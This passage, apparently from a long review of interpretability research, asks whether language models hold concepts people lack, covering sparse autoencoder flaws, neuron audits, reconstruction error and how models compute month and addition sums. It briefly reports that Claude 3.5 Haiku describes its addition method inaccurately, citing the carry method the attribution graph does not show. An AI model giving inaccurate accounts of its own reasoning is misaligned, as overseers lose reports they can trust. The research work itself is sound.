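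The other 70% aren't necessarily meaningless. Suppose the layer has 440,000 real features and each run perfectly captures a random 131,000 of them. The second run would then find 131,000 / 440,000, or 30%, of the features in the first. Real runs don't choose at random, since common features are easier to find than rare ones, but the example shows that every latent could be genuine despite a low rate of recurrence. The low rate is equally compatible with most of the latents being arbitrary fragments.

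Recurrence across seeds doesn't prove that a latent matches a feature, because absorption follows from the loss and every run may make the same kind of mistake. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites work by Dorrell that derives both splitting and absorption from what is optimal under a penalty on total strength. A candidate alien concept should therefore recur across seeds and appear under a method that doesn't share the sparse autoencoder's loss.

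### Polysemanticity that the usual scores miss

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to remove polysemanticity, but some latents still respond to several unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, published in October 2026, argues that the standard tests miss part of the problem. It gives the example of a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A scorer who tests the label "Socrates" on random text will probably see neither subject. The scorer will then predict "inactive" every time, and the label will get a perfect score.

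The study sets out what latents would have to be like to serve as "atomic interpretable units". Each should stand for one concept, no two should duplicate each other, and together they should cover everything, with few active at a time and none permanently silent. It then asks whether the most heavily used latents meet this standard. A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total strength of all latents:

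dominance of latent i = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The researchers ranked latents by average dominance and tested their labels with a new ordering task. The scorer gets three texts, on which the latent's activity is low, medium and high, and has to order them by activity using only the label. A random guess would be right one time in six.

Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, scorers got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and about a third of the autoencoders didn't show it. It was largest for BatchTopK autoencoders, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant quarter 69.9%. It wasn't significant for JumpReLU autoencoders, the type used in Gemma Scope.

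A heavily used latent could be hard to label because it represents one broad concept that is difficult to describe, rather than a mix of concepts. To check, the researchers trained 210 sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts. There too, the dominant latents were less likely to represent a single concept. So heavily used latents do seem more likely to mix concepts, which means that counting every latent equally slightly overstates how much of a model's activity can be clearly labeled.

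In the typical sparse autoencoder, dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-parallel partners as the average active latent. Some of these pairs show what the study calls feature sharding, where two latents add nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but on the same token only 7 times. Yet adding either direction where both latents were naturally inactive made the same next token, "aim", more likely by similar amounts.

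A sparse autoencoder can split a familiar concept into several peculiar ones. If a model has one direction for colour, the autoencoder might assign one latent to colour in sentences about women and another to colour at the start of a paragraph. People don't use such categories, and there is no evidence that the model would either.

### Three readings of a polysemantic latent

The latent mentioned earlier that is active on both Socrates and Los Angeles might reflect a flaw in the sparse autoencoder. The model may have separate features for the philosopher and the city, which the autoencoder covers with one latent because it has too few latents or because its training converged on a poor solution.

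Alternatively, the model itself may use one unit for two familiar concepts, such as Socrates and Los Angeles. Because the two rarely occur together, the model can use the rest of the activation to tell which is present.

The remaining reading is that the latent tracks a single concept that people lack. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* parodies how this might look from outside. An observer who has never heard of thermodynamic entropy studies a unit that tracks it, notices that the unit's activation also rises when two gases mix, and concludes that the unit must be polysemantic. Melting ice and mixing gases look like unrelated triggers to anyone without the concept, which physicists only acquired in the nineteenth century.

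If the mixture comes from a flaw in the tool, other seeds, sizes and methods should put Socrates and Los Angeles in different latents. Absorption shows why the other methods matter most.

If the model packs two concepts into one unit, the mixture should still appear when researchers use a different method, but the unit's effects should depend on context. Strengthening the unit should promote words about philosophy in a passage about Athens and words about the city in a passage about California. Later layers would combine the unit with other information to separate the two cases.

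If the latent represents a single unfamiliar concept, it should do the same job in both contexts and extend consistently to new cases. After studying enough examples, researchers might find that it is also active on a third subject, where the model draws the same kind of conclusion. If they could state the rule, people would have gained a concept, as they did with entropy. If they couldn't, and experts also failed the teaching test described earlier, the latent would be a serious candidate for an alien concept.

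A neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts may also have a simple explanation in its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, it mixes computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it promotes "John" as the next token. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

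### Goodfire's case for neurons

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's latent, which can always be an artifact, a neuron is part of the model. In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata contends that researchers misdiagnosed polysemantic neurons as superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in large models directly.

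The evidence that first persuaded the field included the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Its neurons seemed to represent arbitrary mixtures, and almost none were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated things together, the smaller versions should have been full of strange mixtures.

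Cammarata also revisits a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They took it as the prime example of superposition, with the dog neurons storing the car feature for later neurons to read. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and nobody seems to have published a second example.

The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% had two related functions. The remaining 2–4% were unexplained. In the 2023 study of GPT-2, fewer than 2% of neurons had a good automatic explanation. The two studies used different models, tools and thresholds for a good explanation, so the difference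 in results can't be attributed to any one of these.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last items look unrelated, but each step is easy to follow. Other apparent mixtures came from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until the researchers noticed that it often detected that "boat" would come next.

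In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Like the model described earlier, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts on each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use it, and grouped the neuron's activity by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others, but they concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

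AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge given the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A broad description can pass this test, as in the sourdough example, but the other results are harder to get with one. Activity simulated from the description repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

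Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to the output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

If these findings hold up, they are more direct evidence against alien concepts than nameable latents are, because the neurons were not trained to be sparse or easy to describe, and their responses can't be artifacts of a sparse autoencoder. Many polysemantic latents would then be flaws of the autoencoder, and most of the neurons that early researchers called polysemantic would have been responding to familiar concepts whose connection the researchers had missed.

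Alien concepts would still be possible. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even 2% of its poles is more than 60,000 that nobody has explained. We can only call these poles opaque, since we don't know whether they represent alien concepts. A model could also represent an unfamiliar distinction in a pattern across many neurons, even if each neuron mainly represents something familiar.

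### Objections to the neuron results

How many neurons have "one main job" depends on what counts as one thing and how much weak activity to include, as Cammarata acknowledges. It also depends on how loosely "related" is defined. A sympathetic judge can connect "iy" to "do it yourself", and might connect many other pairs. Watching the neuron develop during training guards against this, but the published percentages don't show how often anyone did so.

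In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) questions whether large models are as sparse as the companion paper suggests. The reply reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each of four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is far too many neurons for a person to follow for a single token, even if every one has a name.

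The same post reports that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of the original 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. That check hasn't yet been run on the model Goodfire used, and the 90% claim hasn't yet been tested directly.

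The results may also not apply to the residual stream, which is where most sparse autoencoders are trained. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward layers, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. The residual stream also needs compression much more, since every layer passes its results through it. If Linsefors is right, Goodfire could be correct about neurons and researchers could still need sparse autoencoders, with their splitting and absorption, to read the residual stream.

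The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to defeat safety training. Human concepts are most likely to be enough to explain what a neuron does on ordinary prose, so a neuron with a clear function there could still do something nobody has described on these other kinds of text.

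## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

If a language model has alien concepts, some of them might lie in the part of each activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. No latent covers that part, so nobody can name it, and early sparse autoencoders left a lot of it. The ones that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token, which left as much as 35% unexplained. Whether this unexplained variance is evidence of alien concepts depends on how researchers measure it and what it contains.

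### Three yardsticks

The fraction of variance unexplained compares a reconstruction with the original activation and ignores what the model does next. Prediction loss is a second yardstick. It is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and record how far the loss rises. They often convert the rise into a share:

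loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is the loss when researchers set the whole activation to zero.

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12 when the activation is set to zero, and is 2.24 when the activation is replaced with the reconstruction. The share recovered is (12 − 2.24) / (12 − 2), or 97.6%. This high score is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, and almost any replacement does well by comparison.

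The third measure is the training compute that would produce the same loss. Suppose that loss in this family of models is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then have a loss about 1.12 (10^0.05) times as high, or 2.24, which matches the loss with the reconstruction. So the reconstruction that recovers 97.6% of the loss makes the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

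These invented numbers are close to the real ones for GPT-4. With 16 million latents, Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They preferred the compute figure because even a very poor account of a model can score well on loss recovered. The same objection applies to any linear scale for loss, because the same rise matters more in a better model. Under the power law above, a rise from 4 to 4.5 is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 11, and a rise from 2 to 2.5 by a factor of about 87.

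GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the 10% figure is now mainly of historical interest. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used it to illustrate how much inserting a reconstruction worsens predictions, and nobody seems to have published the same calculation for a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, a model trained with a tenth as much would share most of GPT-4's grammar and common facts, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4's knowledge was in the error. A reconstruction can also worsen predictions by adding mistakes, even where it leaves nothing out.

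An activation can be reconstructed well by one measure and poorly by another. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the first token of a text had unusually low relative reconstruction error. Yet at most layers, replacing its activation with the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions. First-token activations at those layers are more than ten times as long as the others. Earlier research suggests that the model directs attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, to the first token when there is no useful information to bring in.

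### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how such outsized values distort the variance figures. In the middle layers of ten language models, they found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Sparse autoencoders rebuild that direction almost exactly, which makes the overall score look excellent. Delisle and Tan call the variation in all other directions "content". If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

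unexplained share of content ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is only about 1/890, so a sparse autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variance still missed 33% of the content. Across the models in this comparison, sparse autoencoders with 64 active latents per token missed 12–33% of the content. These figures are among the newest, but the models date from 2019 to 2024 and the sparse autoencoders were small, with four latents per activation dimension.

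The correction roughly doubles the unexplained share for the sparse autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, but increases it by only 2–5% for those in the original Gemma Scope and in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1.

Some of the missing content could have been captured. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the content error fell by about a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to 22%, and by 1–5% for the other models.

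The dominant direction also produced latents that a search for alien concepts might wrongly select. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 typically failed to recur when they changed the random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. Most of the unstable latents were arbitrary pieces of the dominant direction. In Pythia-1.4B, with one language model labelling the 100 most important latents and another scoring the labels, the score was 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. It rose to 0.73 when the dominant direction was set aside. With the two language models' roles swapped, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74. So the original latents had large effects and poor labels, as an alien concept might, but the cause was a quirk of training.

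### Why larger sparse autoencoders stop helping

Adding latents reduces the error, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 with different numbers of latents, n, and different numbers active per token, k. Their formula has one term that shrinks towards zero as n grows and another that depends only on k:

unexplained share = (term that shrinks with n) + e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

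The second term is about 0.20 when k is 32 and 0.18 when k is 128. Taken at face value, this means a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 would leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained at these levels of sparsity, however many latents it had.

An unlimited sparse autoencoder could rebuild everything perfectly, so the floor can't be literal, and Gao and colleagues initially expected none. They suspect that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the error from the least structured ones shrinks too slowly to show on the curve. To test how pure noise would behave, they trained sparse autoencoders on random Gaussian numbers. Multiplying the number of latents by ten reduced the error by only about 9%, compared with about 45% for activations from GPT-2 Small. A noisy component would therefore look much like a floor, as would anything else that sparse autoencoders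 learn very slowly.

### What the error is made of

Engels and colleagues studied the error using 329 sparse autoencoders that other researchers had released for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted simple formulas to 150,000 of them, and tested the formulas on the rest.

One formula predicted the squared length of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and it accounted for 70–95% of the variation. A second formula multiplied the activation by a fixed matrix to predict the error vector, and it accounted for 15–72% of the variation. Most reconstructions were slightly shorter than the original activations, but a check showed that the second formula did more than correct for this.

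It may seem odd that such simple formulas can predict what a sparse autoencoder gets wrong. But suppose that an activation is

x = 3d₁ + 2d₂ + 1d₃

with the three directions at right angles, and that the sparse autoencoder has latents only for d₁ and d₂. Its error is the part of x along d₃, and a fixed matrix can read that part straight from x. If d₃ is always either absent or present at strength 1, a weighted sum can also give the error's squared length, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. Missing features of this kind therefore make an error predictable.

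Engels and colleagues split the error accordingly:

x − x̂ = Bx + N(x)

B is the matrix that predicts the error best, so Bx is the linear error, and N(x) is the nonlinear error that remains. They also proposed a formula for where the error comes from:

x − x̂ = (features with no latent) + (dense signals) + (errors introduced by the sparse autoencoder)

They think the linear error consists mostly of the first two terms and the nonlinear error mostly of the third. To check this on activations whose make-up they knew, they treated a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions as activations, hid some of the latents, and added known amounts of noise to stand in for the other two terms. Their estimates of the two terms had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. However, the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so it only works if the artificial data resemble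 real activations in the right ways.

The split between linear and nonlinear error also helps explain why making sparse autoencoders larger has limited benefits. Larger ones mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones, and multiplying a small one's error by a constant gave a good estimate of a large one's. In the middle layers, with sparsity held fixed, the linear error shrank as the number of latents grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little.

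### Six explanations and what they predict

Several things could make up the remainder, and each would leave different traces.

| What the remainder could be | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| Familiar concepts too rare to have a latent | Larger or more specialised sparse autoencoders find them, and people can name them |
| Dense signals, present on a large share of tokens | Some latents are active very often, and retraining brings them back |
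| Curved structures | Many nearly parallel latents cover one structure, and extra latents find few new subjects |
| Encoder error | A better encoder closes the gap without any new directions |
| Noise | The error shrinks very slowly with size, and removing it does no harm |
| Alien concepts | Stable structure affects the output, but people can't learn to recognise what it tracks |

Rare familiar concepts seem to account for a fair amount of the error. The linear error shrinks as sparse autoencoders grow, as we would expect if larger ones were picking up missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tested the idea by training sparse autoencoders on medical text. If medical concepts are missed by general-purpose sparse autoencoders because the concepts are rare in ordinary text, specialised ones should find them. The specialised sparse autoencoders left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's,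 and a larger share of it was nonlinear, which fits this explanation.

To see what else the error contains, Engels and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and labels for its latents were about five percentage points less accurate. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. Both differences support that interpretation, but gaps of about five points are only modest evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

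The encoder accounts for only a small part of a sparse autoencoder's error. Engels and colleagues kept each sparse autoencoder's directions but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best latents and strengths on each token. This cut the total error by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error does come from the sparse autoencoder's own mistakes, the cause may be its directions, which splitting and absorption can distort. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

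The error is hard to explain as pure noise with no effect on later layers. When Engels and colleagues added either part of it back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The improvement doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains concepts, because correcting the sparse autoencoder's mistakes would also improve predictions.

### Latents that are active very often

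Some latents, called dense latents, are active on 10–50% of tokens. They are hard to name from example texts because the examples cover all kinds of subjects. Researchers disagreed about whether dense latents reflect the language model or poor training of the sparse autoencoder, and some tried to remove them by adding a penalty to the loss.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether something in the activations of Gemma 2 2B causes dense latents. They removed the directions of the dense latents from every activation in a late layer and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents as usual, so the cause was something in the activations.

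Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a sparse autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs in GPT-2 Small and suspected that training had failed, with the second latent cancelling unwanted activity in the first. The removal experiment makes that explanation less likely in general, though it could still hold for some pairs.

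Sun and colleagues worked out what several groups of dense latents do:

- Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text.
- Some separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Some, in the last layers, make next tokens that start with a particular letter more or less likely.
- Some affect how certain the model's prediction is.

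The latents in the last group look the strangest. The texts that activate them show no pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly fragments that the model rarely saw in training. But removing one of these latents changed how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze a later step that rescales the activation, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence. Confidence is a familiar idea, but neither of the usual ways of naming a latent, by the texts that activate it or the tokens it promotes, would have revealed it here.

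Another group of latents is harder to classify. In one text, a pair of latents in a middle layer seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer, and in another text the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of each such pair and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

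They suggest that these latents mark whichever topic is under discussion, rather than having a fixed meaning. A person reading a dialogue might keep track of "the first speaker" and "the second speaker" in the same way. But they can't rule out that the latents instead track some general property that is hard to interpret. That property could be an alien concept or a familiar one that nobody has thought of as an explanation.

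Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are mixtures of sparse features. Most of the detailed work was on a single model from 2024.

Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, so they aren't in the remainder, but they show that models carry some information on a large share of tokens. A sparse autoencoder has only a few dozen latents available per token, so it may be unable to rebuild all of that information, even if it is ordinary.

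### How curved structures could crowd out rare features

Some features may be curves or surfaces in activation space instead of single directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked how these curves and surfaces would affect the number of features a sparse autoencoder finds.

If every feature is either present or absent, a sparse autoencoder needs only one latent for each, and a larger autoencoder uses its extra latents for rarer features. But if a feature's values lie on a circle, the autoencoder can cover the circle with a few latents, then reduce the loss a little further by using dozens, each active on a short arc. If the circular feature occurs often enough, these small gains can outweigh the benefit of giving a latent to a rare feature.

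In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss from using n latents to represent a curved structure is proportional to n^−β. When β is smaller than α, the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero as the sparse autoencoder grows. In a simulation with α = 0.5 where only the most common feature was curved, a sparse autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and almost all the other latents went to the curved one.

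If this crowding happens in practice, many of the missing features could be ordinary subjects that the sparse autoencoder missed because it used its latents on a common structure. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether it does, because nobody knows α or β for a real language model. They also found that when their artificial structures varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the sparse autoencoders stopped gaining from extra latents early on. If real structures are like that, crowding may be a minor problem.

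### From unexplained variance to alien content

None of these studies searched the remainder for anything that would pass the earlier tests for an alien concept. Without such a search, the only argument that the remainder contains alien concepts is based on its size, and that argument depends on sparse autoencoders reconstructing the concepts people understand and missing the others.

There is no reason to expect alien concepts to be concentrated in what a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, because nothing in its training distinguishes human concepts from others. An alien concept with its own direction would get a latent as easily as an equally common human one. Its variance would then count as explained, and the concept would be among the latents nobody can name. A sparse autoencoder may also reconstruct a familiar quantity badly because the quantity is present on every token or because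 the model stores it on a curve. Sparse autoencoders miss things that are rare, dense or curved, and these properties have little to do with whether people have the concept.

Variance is also a poor measure of how much an activation represents. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction has 99.9% of the variance, and it seems to serve mainly as a default target for attention. What the model represents about the subject of the text must therefore be mostly in the remaining 0.1%. Prediction loss is a better measure because it depends on what the model uses, but a rise in loss doesn't show whether the missing information was familiar to people. Loss would rise whether the autoencoder missed an alien concept or information about who is speaking in a dialogue.

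If a sparse autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, the 80% it explains may still include alien concepts. We therefore can't conclude that 20% of the model is alien, or even that at most 20% is.

Even a small remainder isn't reassuring, because the published percentages are averages over mostly ordinary text and the error can be larger elsewhere. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs in small models trained on children's stories and in Llama 3.1 8B. Inputs unlike the training data needed more active latents and often had a larger reconstruction error. That could be because the sparse autoencoder had seen little text of that kind, but a good average score is still weak evidence of how well it works in the unusual situations where people might most want to know what a model is doing.

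Even on ordinary text, rare features hardly affect the average. A feature that is present on one token in a million, and makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length there, contributes about a ten-millionth of the total. A sparse autoencoder could miss 10,000 such features and lose only about 0.1% of the variance, yet any one of them might determine the model's answer on the few tokens where it is present.

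## Unfamiliar computations on familiar concepts

A model could represent only concepts that people recognise and still process them in ways no person would. A taxi driver and a satnav can both plan a route along the same streets, but the satnav does it by comparing thousands of routes, which no driver does.

As with alien concepts, a procedure is alien if people can't describe it well enough to predict what it will do with new inputs. A procedure that people can describe but would never choose is only unfamiliar. The line between concepts and procedures isn't perfectly sharp, because a procedure has intermediate results and a model might need an alien concept for one of them. The shape of a representation also doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Pierucci and colleagues treat these as separate questions, so a curved representation may stand for something as ordinary as the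 month.

### Months on a circle

Language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, reflecting how they repeat. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a plane in GPT-2's activations where the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, and another circle for the months. Positions between the days also have meaning. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does.

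The circle is not very strange, since people draw clock faces and calendar wheels. But a sparse autoencoder hides it, because the sparsity penalty favours giving each day its own latent, as in feature splitting. The labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on would all be correct, but they wouldn't show that the days form a circle.

Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. They scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how hard each was to split into simpler parts, and the groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They did not know why they found so few other interpretable structures. Some of the other high-ranking groups may have meanings that they missed.

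The researchers also tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right. They moved the activation for the starting month to another month's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. This suggested that the model answers by rotating around the circle, so that adding six months to August means moving half a turn to February.

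There was already reason for caution, because GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) then found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers instead of rotating the month circle. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

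To show this, they found which part of the activation at the end of the question holds the result, and copied that part into an ordinary addition problem. The model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. It never output a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, made the model answer "February".

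The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues intervened at the word for the month, where the circle records which month the question is about. The addition happens later, at the end of the question, and Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle there until several layers after the addition.

The newer account also makes the model's method look more human. Someone unsure what comes six months after August might well count August as 8, add 6 and subtract 12. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have trouble with the last step. On questions it answers wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns the sum back into a month.

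### Adding numbers by rotation

The addition itself is less familiar. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number a as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle, returning to the same point every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The models combine one line with four circles.

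Each circle works like a dial on which the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, the model can add their angles. For 36 + 59, the dials give:

| Dial repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

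The model stores cosines and sines rather than angles, but it can get the sum's cosine from a formula taught in school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On the dial that repeats every 10, this is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

The last dial alone gives the answer, but the others make it less sensitive to small errors. Neighbouring numbers on the last dial are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 4° would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial that repeats every 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so much larger errors leave the last digit unchanged. No dial distinguishes 95 from 195, which may be why some answers in the month experiment were exactly 100 too high.

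There is good evidence that the models use this representation. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activation for the first number with the one their formula predicts, the replacement had about 86% as much effect on the score of the correct answer as the real activation. The formula worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything about how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles, and only suspect that models use the trigonometric formula.

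Feucht and colleagues got closer to that step in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of its neurons, that account for most of that layer's contribution to tasks involving addition, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each with its own circle of values, and the outputs of a group add up to a vector at the angle for the sum.

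### Tracing a sum through latents

An attribution graph shows how latents affect one another while a model processes a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the current method, which works in four steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's feed-forward parts, and substitute them for those parts.
2. Run the prompt and add an error node wherever the transcoders' output differs from the original model's, so that the final output stays the same.
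3. Hold the model's attention fixed and calculate how much each active latent, input token and error node directly contributes to each later latent and to the output.
4. Remove the connections that matter least.

In a simple example from Gemma 2 2B, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated latents for Texas, which then activated latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

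*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The calculation split into parallel paths. One path estimated the answer at around 92. Another found that the last digit was 5, using a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together the paths gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it output the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph did not show this procedure. Haiku had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had learned a different method for doing it.

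The two paths resemble the dials, since one handles rough size and the other handles the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported that some parts of a model approximate the size of the answer while others work out remainders, such as whether it is odd or even. But the latents in the attribution graph look like entries in a lookup table, each for adding one kind of number to another, and nothing in the graph looks like a helix.

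Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated and extended the method, think transcoders "shatter" geometric structures. Training encourages a transcoder to preserve information but not the shape in which the model stores it.

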